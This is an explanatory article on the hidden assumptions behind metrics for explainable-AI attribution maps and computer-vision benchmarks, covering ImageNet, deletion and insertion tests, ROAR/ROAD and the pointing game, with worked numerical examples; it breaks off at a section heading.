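# Hidden assumptions in the evaluation of explainable AI and computer vision

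## What a score for an explanation or a vision model claims

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show why a model gave a particular answer. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which are programs that take in the pixels of a photograph and return a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "husky", "wolf" or "acoustic guitar". The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Training, not a programmer, produces the rule that connects pixels to labels. It adjusts millions of internal numbers (the weights) until the answers match the labels that people attached to a large set of example photographs. The resulting rule often works very well, but nobody can read it from the weights.

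The most studied kind of explanation for such a model is the attribution map, which gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its importance to the model's output. It is also called a saliency map or heatmap, since the scores usually appear as a coloured overlay on the photograph. Attribution methods produce these maps. Grad-CAM, for example, uses signals inside the network to show roughly which regions raised the model's score for a label. Integrated Gradients starts from an empty image, often a plain black one, moves towards the real photograph in small steps, and adds up how much each pixel changes the output along the way. Different methods can give conflicting maps for the same model and photograph, so researchers have invented ways to score the maps. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that propose a metric for explanations or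 a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

Vision models are scored on benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and test images, a metric, and a public ranking. The most influential benchmark in computer vision is the ImageNet challenge, in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A common score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first answer matches the recorded label. The challenge itself counted an image as correct if any of five guesses matched, and under that rule the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers took this drop as a measure of progress in image classification generally.

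### From a number to a verdict

Evaluations of attribution maps and of vision models rely on the same two inferences. A procedure produces a number, and people interpret it as measuring a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly, such as faithfulness or visual understanding. They then treat the construct as merit, concluding that an attribution method deserves trust or that one model is better than another.

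Suppose a researcher blackens the pixels that a saliency map marks as important, and the classifier's score for "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The drop itself is only a measurement. "The map shows what the model used" is a claim about a construct, and "Hospitals should use this method" is a claim about merit. A hidden assumption is an untested premise in one of these steps, such as that the score fell because the dog was no longer visible, rather than because the classifier had never seen a photograph with a blacked-out region.

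Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic as M ∧ A → I: a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They break the chain into smaller links, and their worked case is the claim that better ImageNet scores mean progress on image classification. The benchmark reports an average error over n test images,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to image xᵢ, yᵢ is the recorded label and ℓ counts the mismatch. To treat this as the error on fresh images of the same kind (they call this generalization), one has to assume that the model is independent of the test images, that the images are independent draws from one population, and that there are enough of them. ImageNet strained the independence assumption, because researchers spent years adapting their designs to results on the same images. When a team rebuilt the test set in 2019, following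 the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. Their order stayed the same. The gap was also smaller for newer models, which is why the team blamed subtle differences in how it had collected the photographs rather than years of tuning.

Broader claims need further assumptions. Extrapolation extends the result to other benchmarks and metrics. Conceptualization extends it to image classification in general, which requires that the classes, photographs and scoring rule capture the task. Giving each image a single label is one weakness, since about a fifth of ImageNet's photographs have several plausible labels. Acting on the score requires a decision rule that reflects what people want, treats subgroups fairly and does no wider damage. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the image of a bridge to show that the whole inference fails if any one part of it fails.

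When a hidden assumption is exposed, a narrower claim often still holds. ImageNet scores are poor evidence of a model's absolute error rate on image classification in general, but they can mostly be trusted to show which of two models is better, because the order tends to carry over to other datasets.

Treating the property a score measures as merit also has consequences outside research, because a regulator who relies on the score relies on every assumption behind it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, note that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, want standard metrics for explanations so that developers can show compliance with the Act's transparency rules.

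### The husky and the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple model on features from an existing Google network. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow had become a shortcut, a pattern that yields correct answers without the ability the test is meant to measure.

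The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. Before seeing the explanations, ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow as a possible cue. Afterward, only three trusted it, and 25 named snow.

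An attribution map for the husky that the classifier called a wolf could mark the snow or the dog. The snow map would be faithful, meaning it reflects what the model used. The dog map would be plausible, meaning it looks reasonable to a person, who would also look at the animal. But it would be false, and it would have left those ten students trusting a classifier that detects snow.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction.

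Outside a rigged experiment, the reader sees one map and does not know whether it is faithful to the model. A map that highlights the snow may be a faithful map of a bad model or a failed map of a good one, and a map that highlights the dog may be a faithful map of a good model or a failed map that hides a bad one. Dembinsky and colleagues find that someone who judges by how the map looks reaches the right conclusion only when the model and the map are both sound.

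### Six families of criteria

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit for scoring explanations, groups the metrics into six families. Quantus implements all the example metrics in the table.

| Family | What a good score rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The pixels that the map ranks highest affect the model's output most | Pixel flipping: alter pixels in the map's order and track the class score |
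| Localisation | High scores fall inside a region of interest, usually the labelled object | Pointing game: does the highest-scoring pixel lie on the object? |
| Robustness | The map barely changes when the image barely changes and the output stays about the same | Max-sensitivity: the largest change in the map across many slight changes to the image |
| Randomisation | The map changes when someone scrambles the model or the labels | Model parameter randomisation: replace weights with random ones and compare the maps |
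| Complexity | The map relies on few pixels | Sparseness: how far the importance is concentrated in a few pixels |
| Axioms | The map obeys a stated mathematical rule | Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for a reference image |

A map does not have to do well on all six. The snow map should do well on faithfulness, but it fails localisation if the region of interest is the outline of the dog. Quantus' *User guidelines* explain that a sound map may get a low localisation score because the model ignores the object. They also warn that a metric may measure something other than what its inventor claims, and give the use of entropy to stand for complexity as an example. They advise users to include a control whose correct result is known in advance, such as a random attribution map. If a faithfulness metric does not distinguish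 a real map from a random one, its other results are hard to trust.

Broader premises sit underneath. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language models, found three behind the faithfulness tests of their day:

- The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
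- The prediction assumption holds that a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Robustness tests lean on this one.
- The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest. It is what lets researchers remove pixels in order of importance and expect the output to follow.

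None of the three assumptions is safe to rely on. The snow detector and a classifier that recognizes the animals themselves would agree on any test set where every wolf stands in snow and no husky does, so matching predictions on such a test set are poor evidence of matching reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the linearity assumption, but they also think counterexamples have become too easy to find. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong somewhere, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, than see another proof that it sometimes fails.

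### Why explanations have no answer key

People can label the test images for a classifier because they can see that a photograph shows a husky. They cannot label the correct attribution map in the same way, because the photograph does not show which pixels the model used. A person can outline the dog, but the outline marks only where the dog is and perhaps where a person would look, and the snow detector used neither. Experts cannot solve this by judging the maps, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

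A model's owner can inspect its weights, but that isn't enough to determine whether an explanation is correct. Hedström and colleagues note in the Quantus paper that the field has no universally accepted definition of a correct explanation. People therefore have both an incomplete understanding of the model and no shared definition of "important".

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) describes evaluation as three functions in a row. A model turns an image into a prediction, an attribution method turns the prediction into a map, and a metric turns the map into a score. Researchers can check the prediction against a label, but they have nothing to check the map against, and therefore nothing to check the score against. To illustrate this, the paper uses two metrics, both meant to measure faithfulness, to score three attribution methods on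 a small network that recognises handwritten digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds. The simplest method, which maps how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, came first under one metric and last under the other. The two rankings cannot both be right about the same property, and ordinary data give no way to tell which is wrong.

Researchers can test an explanation method on models whose important features they already know. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME works on small text classifiers, but applying the result to a deep network that processes photographs requires the further assumption that LIME works similarly there. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied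 Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still described validating faithfulness as an open problem because the proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### Validity and reliability

The terms "reliability" and "validity" come from psychologists, who faced this difficulty long before computer scientists did because intelligence and anxiety can't be observed directly either. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives consistent results when someone repeats it or changes settings that should not matter. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Suppose a metric rated every attribution map by how close its brightest pixel lay to the centre of the picture. It would be reliable, because it would give the same map the same score each time. The scores might look sensible,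 because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, but they would not be a valid measure of how well the map explains the model.

Hedström, Bommer and their co-authors conclude that, without an answer key, researchers can test a metric's reliability by repeating the measurement under controlled changes, but cannot directly test whether the metric measures what it should. Validity therefore has to rest on indirect evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% supplied any such evidence.

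Some claims based on a score need more evidence than others. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which is directly measurable, from claims about a construct, such as understanding. "This model will label next month's photographs from the same cameras correctly" is a claim about a criterion. Claiming that "this model understands images" goes much further beyond any test score, because understanding is a construct, so it needs correspondingly more evidence. Four kinds of evidence matter most for vision models and their explanations.

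Content evidence concerns whether a test covers everything the construct includes. ImageNet's organisers made the challenge harder by adding 90 dog breeds, which alone make up 9% of its 1,000 classes. That selection suits a claim about telling similar things apart, but it overrepresents dogs for a claim about image classification in general.

Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. The digit experiment clearly failed to show it, since two faithfulness metrics put the same method at opposite ends of the ranking.

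A measure should also not track constructs other than the one it is meant to measure, and evidence that it doesn't is called discriminant evidence. For faithfulness, the obvious construct to rule out is plausibility. If a faithfulness metric is applied to the two maps of the misclassified husky and scores the one on the dog higher, it is measuring plausibility instead.

Criterion evidence links a score to an outcome or standard outside the test. ImageNet accuracy has some evidence of this kind. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image datasets, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as on ImageNet. Such evidence is harder to get for metrics that score the faithfulness of attribution maps, because the natural standard would be a set of maps already known to be faithful.

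## Deletion and insertion: removing the pixels an explanation marks

The faithfulness test called pixel flipping has two widely used versions, deletion and insertion. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined both in *RISE* because they wanted a test that did not depend on human opinion. A classifier may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, and a person's outline of the car would leave out the road. Deletion and insertion use the classifier and the explanation's map instead of a human outline.

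Deletion works like this:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and record the probability of its top label.
2. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
3. Overwrite the highest-ranked few per cent with a replacement value, such as black, and run the classifier again.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the photograph remains.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels overwritten, and compute the area under the curve.

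The area is in effect the average probability over all the steps, so it lies between 0 and 1. A low area is good, because it means the probability fell sharply once the top-ranked pixels were removed. Insertion instead starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the photograph's pixels, most important first, so a high area is good.

Using the area under the deletion or insertion curve to measure faithfulness assumes that a replaced pixel carries no information, so that the classifier treats black as missing content, as a person would. It also assumes that the classifier's output on the altered image shows how it processed the original.

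Petsiuk and colleagues knew that both a constant colour and blur could fail as replacements for missing pixels. They warned that a classifier may label an oval region restored onto a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, which has no sharp edges, and noted that this raised every method's score. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Each choice is sensible on its own, but blur then counts as an absence of information in insertion and as leftover information in deletion.

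### A two-pixel example

The choice of replacement value matters even for a model simple enough to check by hand. For example, the model f = 2a + b outputs 5 for an image with a = 1 and b = 3. The only possible explanations are "a matters most" and "b matters most", and deletion should give the better score to the one whose order lowers the output faster.

| Replacement values | Remove a first | Remove b first | Better explanation |
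|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 5, 3, 0 (sum 8) | 5, 2, 0 (sum 7) | b matters most |
| a = 0, b = 2.5 | 5, 3, 2.5 (sum 10.5) | 5, 4.5, 2.5 (sum 12) | a matters most |

Both rows use the same model and image. Insertion also ranks b above a when it starts from zero, since restoring b first gives 0, 3, 5 and restoring a first gives 0, 2, 5. From the second starting point it ranks a above b, since restoring a first gives 2.5, 4.5, 5 and restoring b first gives 2.5, 3, 5.

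In any linear model, replacing pixel i lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the pixel's weight, xᵢ its value and rᵢ its replacement. The best deletion order sorts the pixels by that quantity. Neither explanation is exactly wrong, because each is relative to a different replacement value. If b is usually near 2.5, a value of 3 is close to normal, and a accounts for most of the difference in output. The problem arises when a researcher uses black because it is the software's default and then reports the result as faithfulness in general.

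Some attribution methods also compare the image with a reference. Integrated Gradients does this, and if its reference equals the replacement used in the test, its scores on a linear model are exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), the drop in output when pixel i is replaced. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that four methods get the best possible deletion score on a linear model when the replacement is zero: Integrated Gradients, the simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, Occlusion (which covers one region at a time and records the drop) and RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the two tests. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the dataset's average colour so that the metric does not match the black reference of Integrated Gradients.

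Picard and colleagues also claim that if the evaluator adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, the optimal method becomes Saliency, which in a linear model ranks the pixels by weight alone. The claim is wrong, and its proof has a sign error. Such noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. In the two-pixel model, the average output goes 5, 6, 6.5 when starting with a and 5, 5.5, 6.5 when starting with b. The lowest deletion score comes from starting with the smallest weight, which reverses Saliency's order. Noise that averages zero would leave every order tied. Their broader point, that the optimal explanation depends on the replacement, doesn't need this result, since the table above shows it with constants.

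### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

To find out how much this matters for real networks, Picard and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated it with 11 kinds of replacement:

- a single colour: black, a random colour, the dataset's average, the image's own average or the median
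- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the removed pixels themselves, shuffled across the whole image or within a small neighbourhood
- the image with part of its frequency content scrambled, either the strength of the frequencies or their alignment.

All of these are reasonable ways to remove part of a picture, but the ranking of the explanation methods under deletion changed substantially depending on which one was used. The same happened on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a set.

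Part of the reason is that the replacement values themselves affect the classification. When the researchers fed the ResNet-50 images made up only of replacement values, it classified most of them with high confidence. A deletion curve that ends on such an image therefore ends with evidence for whatever class the network associates with that colour or texture, rather than with zero evidence.

Insertion looked far better than deletion at first. Across 14,000 explanations of the ResNet-50, its ranking of the methods stayed fairly steady whatever replaced the missing pixels. But a reliable ranking can still be wrong, and the researchers suggested that this one was steady because insertion relies heavily on images unlike the training data. At every step they measured how out-of-distribution the altered image was, using the distance between the network's internal features for that image and those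 for the nearest known example. On average, about 80% of the insertion score accumulated on images that were out-of-distribution by this measure, whereas deletion accumulated most of its score early, on images still close to ordinary photographs. Insertion starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, so it favours whichever map makes the image resemble that data in the fewest steps. That could produce a stable ranking without telling us much about what the network used in the original photograph. The 80% figure depends on the threshold for calling an image out-of-distribution, and insertion's ranking was less stable on the transformer.

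*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already argued for deletion over insertion on similar grounds, since deletion starts at the photograph and insertion starts far from it. It also found that sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they bring back useful secondary detail early. Neither advantage has an obvious connection to faithfulness. These advantages would explain why RISE, which produces smooth maps, does especially well on insertion, while the paper's own method leads on deletion.

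Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score so that the two tests might correct each other, and the rankings were more consistent in their experiments. When Picard and colleagues tried the combined score on 12 explanation methods and 10 ways of replacing pixels, the rankings were inconsistent again. They attributed the difference to the earlier experiments' use of only mild replacements, which keep the image looking natural but remove little information.

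That suggests a trade-off, which they then measured. A good replacement should remove information, which they gauged by how far the network's raw class scores drop, and keep the image in distribution. Among the 11 replacements, those that removed more information also pushed the images further out of distribution, and none did well on both.

### Retraining after removal

Researchers had worried from early on that removing pixels produces strange images, and Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained from scratch on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still in the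 remaining tenth of the pixels. The original network failed because it had not been trained on such images. A steep deletion curve may therefore show little more than the network's failure on unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) made the same point about pixel flipping by adding random masking to a comparison of attribution methods. Masking isolated pixels lowered the class score by more than the loss of information could explain.

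Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. For each attribution method, they removed the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained five new networks on the altered data and measured their accuracy. A good method should cause a large drop. They first ran a known-answer test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking, with the useless features on top, lowered accuracy quickly and so looked good. With retraining, accuracy under that ranking held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained, so ROAR correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

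On three datasets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a modified gradient method) did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random.

ROAR fixes the mismatch between training and test images by retraining the model, but it assumes that the retrained network relies on the same pixels as the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues admit that these are different models and that redundancy can make the test's results misleading. Suppose a map correctly marks the snow as the evidence the husky classifier uses, and someone removes the snow and retrains. The new network can learn to tell the animals apart by their faces, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score.

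### What the holes give away

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape and position of the removed region. Suppose the label is "left" or "right", depending on where an object stands. A good map marks the object, the evaluator blacks it out, and the new network learns to predict the label from the position of the black patch. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested whether this happens with real maps. They trained a network on only the masks, meaning the pattern of removed and kept pixels without any image content. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network that had the full images. In ROAR, a map can therefore score worse because it traces the object closely. This may be part of why some methods did worse than random, since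 a random mask contains no information about the label.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills in the removed pixels to hide where they were. It assumes that each missing pixel is roughly the weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise to stop a network from detecting the pattern. An earlier review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), had also used simple inpainting to avoid visual artefacts, but ROAD came with an analysis of why the filling matters.

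Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the rank correlation between the two lists was about zero (1 would mean identical order). When they used averages of neighbouring pixels instead, it rose to about 0.6. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so the researchers dropped the retraining. This cut the time to evaluate one method from over an hour to 33 seconds.

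Agreement between removal orders is again only evidence of reliability, and Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because one method may be good at finding the pixels that matter and another at finding those that don't. The assumption about neighbours also works better for scattered gaps in small photographs than for a hole the size of a dog, which the equations can only fill by extending the colours at the edge smoothly across the middle.

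Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further problem with both ROAR and ROAD by blurring finished attribution maps. A blur uses only the map, so it cannot add any information about the model. Yet of 81 comparisons across three datasets, blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 or 76, depending on the type of blur, and the ROAD score in 76 or 78. Smoothing a noisy map sometimes makes it more usable, even if it adds no information, so their control experiment is stronger evidence of a problem. On a dataset of 200 bird species, a network retrained after half of the pixels were removed at random had 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Neither mask uses any information about the model, but under ROAR the rectangle would count as a much better explanation, simply because one large hole destroys more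 of a picture than thousands of tiny ones.

### Fillings that put the evidence back

A modern image generator can fill a large hole without making the image look strange, but Picard and colleagues object that it may restore what the evaluator meant to remove. In their version of the husky example, the classifier relies on snow and the map marks the snow, but the generator paints new snow in its place to match the rest of the scene. If the evaluator removes the dog instead, the generator may fill that area with snow too, adding to the evidence the classifier relies on. In another of their examples, two very different masks led to nearly the same reconstruction, so the maps behind them would get similar deletion scores.

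This test assumes that the surroundings do not let the generator rebuild what the model used. If the rest of the photograph predicts the snow, deleting the snow pixels does not remove that information from the photograph. But an attribution map is meant to identify the pixels this classifier used, and a test that cannot detect the loss of those pixels is of little help in judging whether it does.

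Picard and colleagues conclude that a replacement should depend on the model rather than the image, because what counts as an empty picture differs between networks. They search for an image that sets all the features entering the network's final layer to zero, leaving only that layer's built-in constants. To make the result look less artificial, they fix the strength of its spatial frequencies at the dataset average and let the search adjust only their alignment. The nine networks they tried produced visibly different "empty" images. On the two measures, information removed and distance from ordinary images, this replacement offered a better compromise than the other 11.

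It is the most principled proposal so far, but the researchers concede that the search may not find the best image. The zero-feature condition also applies only to the complete replacement image, whereas nearly all the steps in deletion and insertion use mixtures of photograph and replacement, for which the condition guarantees nothing. The comparison somewhat favours the new replacement, because zeroing the features used to compute the class scores comes close to directly optimising the measure of removed information. Even a better compromise cannot establish whether the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more correct.

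### Leaving patches out altogether

Vision transformers let researchers remove pixels more directly. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) pointed out that a convolutional network needs a value in every position because it slides filters across a full grid of pixels. A transformer works on a set of patches, so researchers can leave some out. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), a ResNet-50 misclassified partly masked images into plausible but wrong categories, while transformers that discarded the masked patches still classified the same images correctly.

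Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much this can change an evaluation. Their model sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They computed deletion scores on 116 test scans, removing patches in four ways. Two replaced the patches with "black" or "white" values outside the range that occurs in the test scans. A third used a milder black, the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocked the patches inside the transformer's computation so that they could not influence the result. The table gives the scores for a random map and three of the methods, with lower scores being better. Gradient Attention Rollout traces how patches influence one another through the layers and weights this influence by its effect on the class score. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

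| How the patches disappear | Random map | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beats a random map by only 0.009, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the gap between random and best grows to 0.176. The scores of the two leading methods barely changed. HiResCAM's score rose to 0.417, and the random map's rose much further, from 0.355 to 0.512, because removing irrelevant patches no longer ruined the prediction. A model that gave the same three probabilities for every scan would average one third across the three classes. The scores with black patches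 are all just above that, which suggests that a few unrealistically dark patches were enough to make the model's output nearly useless, wherever they fell.

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement, but their results support a narrower claim. The replacement mainly affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places under all four treatments, and the differences between them are well within the margins of error. The evidence comes from one task and one model, which was right on only 57% of the test scans.

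Attention masking assumes that a transformer handles a partial set of patches in much the same way as a full one. This is more plausible than assuming that black pixels carry no information, but half a scan is still an unusual input for a model trained on whole scans. The method also doesn't apply to convolutional networks.

### Maps for one class and maps for none

The MRI study raises a problem unrelated to replacement values, which is that deletion gives class-specific maps an advantage over class-agnostic ones. Grad-CAM is class-specific, so it can give one map of the evidence for "malignant" and another for "benign". Raw attention maps are class-agnostic and show which patches the transformer draws on, whatever class it predicts. Deletion tracks the model's confidence in one class, and a class-specific map can be computed for that class. An attention map may correctly mark a patch that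 is evidence against "malignant", but lose points because removing the patch makes the model more confident in "malignant".

Poolpol and colleagues built class-agnostic versions of the class-specific methods to separate this advantage from the quality of the method. They averaged each method's maps over the three classes and used the absolute values of the gradients, so that evidence for and against a class would not cancel out. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to a random map's 0.512, and Gradient Attention Rollout's worsened from 0.336 to 0.409. Plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407. A single ranking of class-specific and class-agnostic maps would have placed Grad-CAM well above plain attention, even though Grad-CAM scored worse when both were class-agnostic.

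Averaging may hurt some methods more than others, and the researchers do not claim that their way of averaging is the best, so the size of Grad-CAM's fall depends on the averaging as well as on Grad-CAM. Using class information is also legitimate, since a radiologist who asks why the model predicted "malignant" wants that information. Maps with and without class information serve different purposes, so ranking them together favors whichever kind suits the metric.

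### The case for keeping the curves

Many researchers still use deletion and insertion. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) argue that if we want maps with a good area under these curves, we should train for it directly. They attach a small network to the classifier and train it to produce maps whose top-ranked pixels, however many are kept, preserve the classifier's prediction. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, their method had the best average insertion-minus-deletion score of the nine methods compared, and the best score on three of the four classifiers. It also did well on a different faithfulness metric, the smallest share of the image that must be deleted to change the predicted label.

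They also tested the objection about replacement values, on one classifier with three methods:

| Replacement | Their method | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The scores shift but the order stays the same. This is compatible with what Picard and colleagues found, because three methods with scores far apart are much harder to reorder than 15 with scores close together. Even here, the gap between RISE and Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur. The winning method had also trained on noise, zero and blur, so its lead under those three is weak evidence of how it would do under a fourth.

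Møller and colleagues are more persuasive about another assumption behind the curves. A single ranking can be ideal at every step only if the best set of 11 pixels always contains the best set of ten, and so on. They call this monotonicity and concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many models. A classifier might recognise a bicycle best by its frame if it can have only a few pixels, and by its two wheels if it can have more. But they argue that every attribution map makes the same assumption by ranking all the pixels once. Avoiding it would require publishing a different map for each number of pixels. So this is a weakness of attribution maps in general, not just of deletion and insertion.

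*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent replacement values among the reasons why studies of attribution methods report conflicting findings. One response is to average the scores from several replacements, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, the mean colour and blur. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any single replacement, but it still depends on which replacements are included. In the two-pixel example, averaging the two rows of the table gives 9.25 for "a matters most" and 9.5 for "b matters most", so the first explanation scores slightly better. If the researcher adds a third replacement that gives scores like those in the first row, the second explanation scores better.

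## The pointing game: checking an explanation against the labelled object

Deletion and insertion need replacement values because they alter the photograph. The pointing game leaves the photograph alone and compares the attribution map with an outline that people have drawn around the labelled object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it. The evaluator takes a photograph that contains, say, a dog and a sofa, asks the attribution method for a map for "dog", and finds the map's highest-scoring pixel. If that pixel lies on a dog, or within 15 pixels of one, it is a hit. Otherwise it is a miss. The accuracy for each class is

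hits / (hits + misses),

and the final score is the average over all classes.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a map can single out one object in a crowded scene, and the game suits that purpose well. Other researchers have since used it to test faithfulness, also called fidelity, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) still lists it among the fidelity measures. Testing faithfulness this way also assumes that the model bases its answer on the region people labelled.

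### One map, three scores

The pointing game checks only the map's highest pixel, so a map can pass even if the rest of it is noise. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed an energy-based version, which adds up the map's scores inside the object's bounding box (a rectangle drawn around the object) and divides the sum by the total over the whole image. Another common measure, intersection over union (IoU), turns the map into a region by keeping every pixel above a threshold, such as half the maximum. It then divides the area this region shares with the object by the area the two cover together.

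These measures can disagree completely. Suppose the object fills eight of an image's 25 cells. A map gives each object cell a score of 0.6, one background cell 1.0, and the remaining 16 cells 0.2.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | The highest cell is background | Miss |
| Energy-based version | 4.8 / (4.8 + 1.0 + 3.2) | 0.53 |
| IoU at half the maximum | 8 shared cells / 9 cells covered | 0.89 |

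IoU also depends heavily on the threshold. At 70% of the maximum, only the background cell is left, and the IoU falls from 0.89 to zero.

Real maps show the same disagreement. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) compares a refinement of Grad-CAM with eight existing methods on 1,401 everyday photographs. The refinement had the best pointing-game score, 94.7% against 88.2% for a variant called Grad-CAM++, but its IoU was only 26.1%, against 42.8% for Grad-CAM++. The labelled objects filled 44% of the image on average, so a diffuse map overlapped more of the box than a compact one. Large objects also inflate the energy score, since even a uniform map puts 44% of its energy into a box of that size. The researchers therefore divide the energy score by the object's share of the image and call the result lift. A uniform map has a lift of 1, and the map in the 25-cell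 example has a lift of 0.53/0.32, or about 1.7.

Even the software's rule for ties can affect the score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that Quantus counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the maximum lies on the object. LIME scores whole patches of pixels at once, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie, which gives it many chances at a hit. Most of LIME's advantage disappeared when the evaluation instead drew one of the tied pixels at random.

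### Evidence outside the outline

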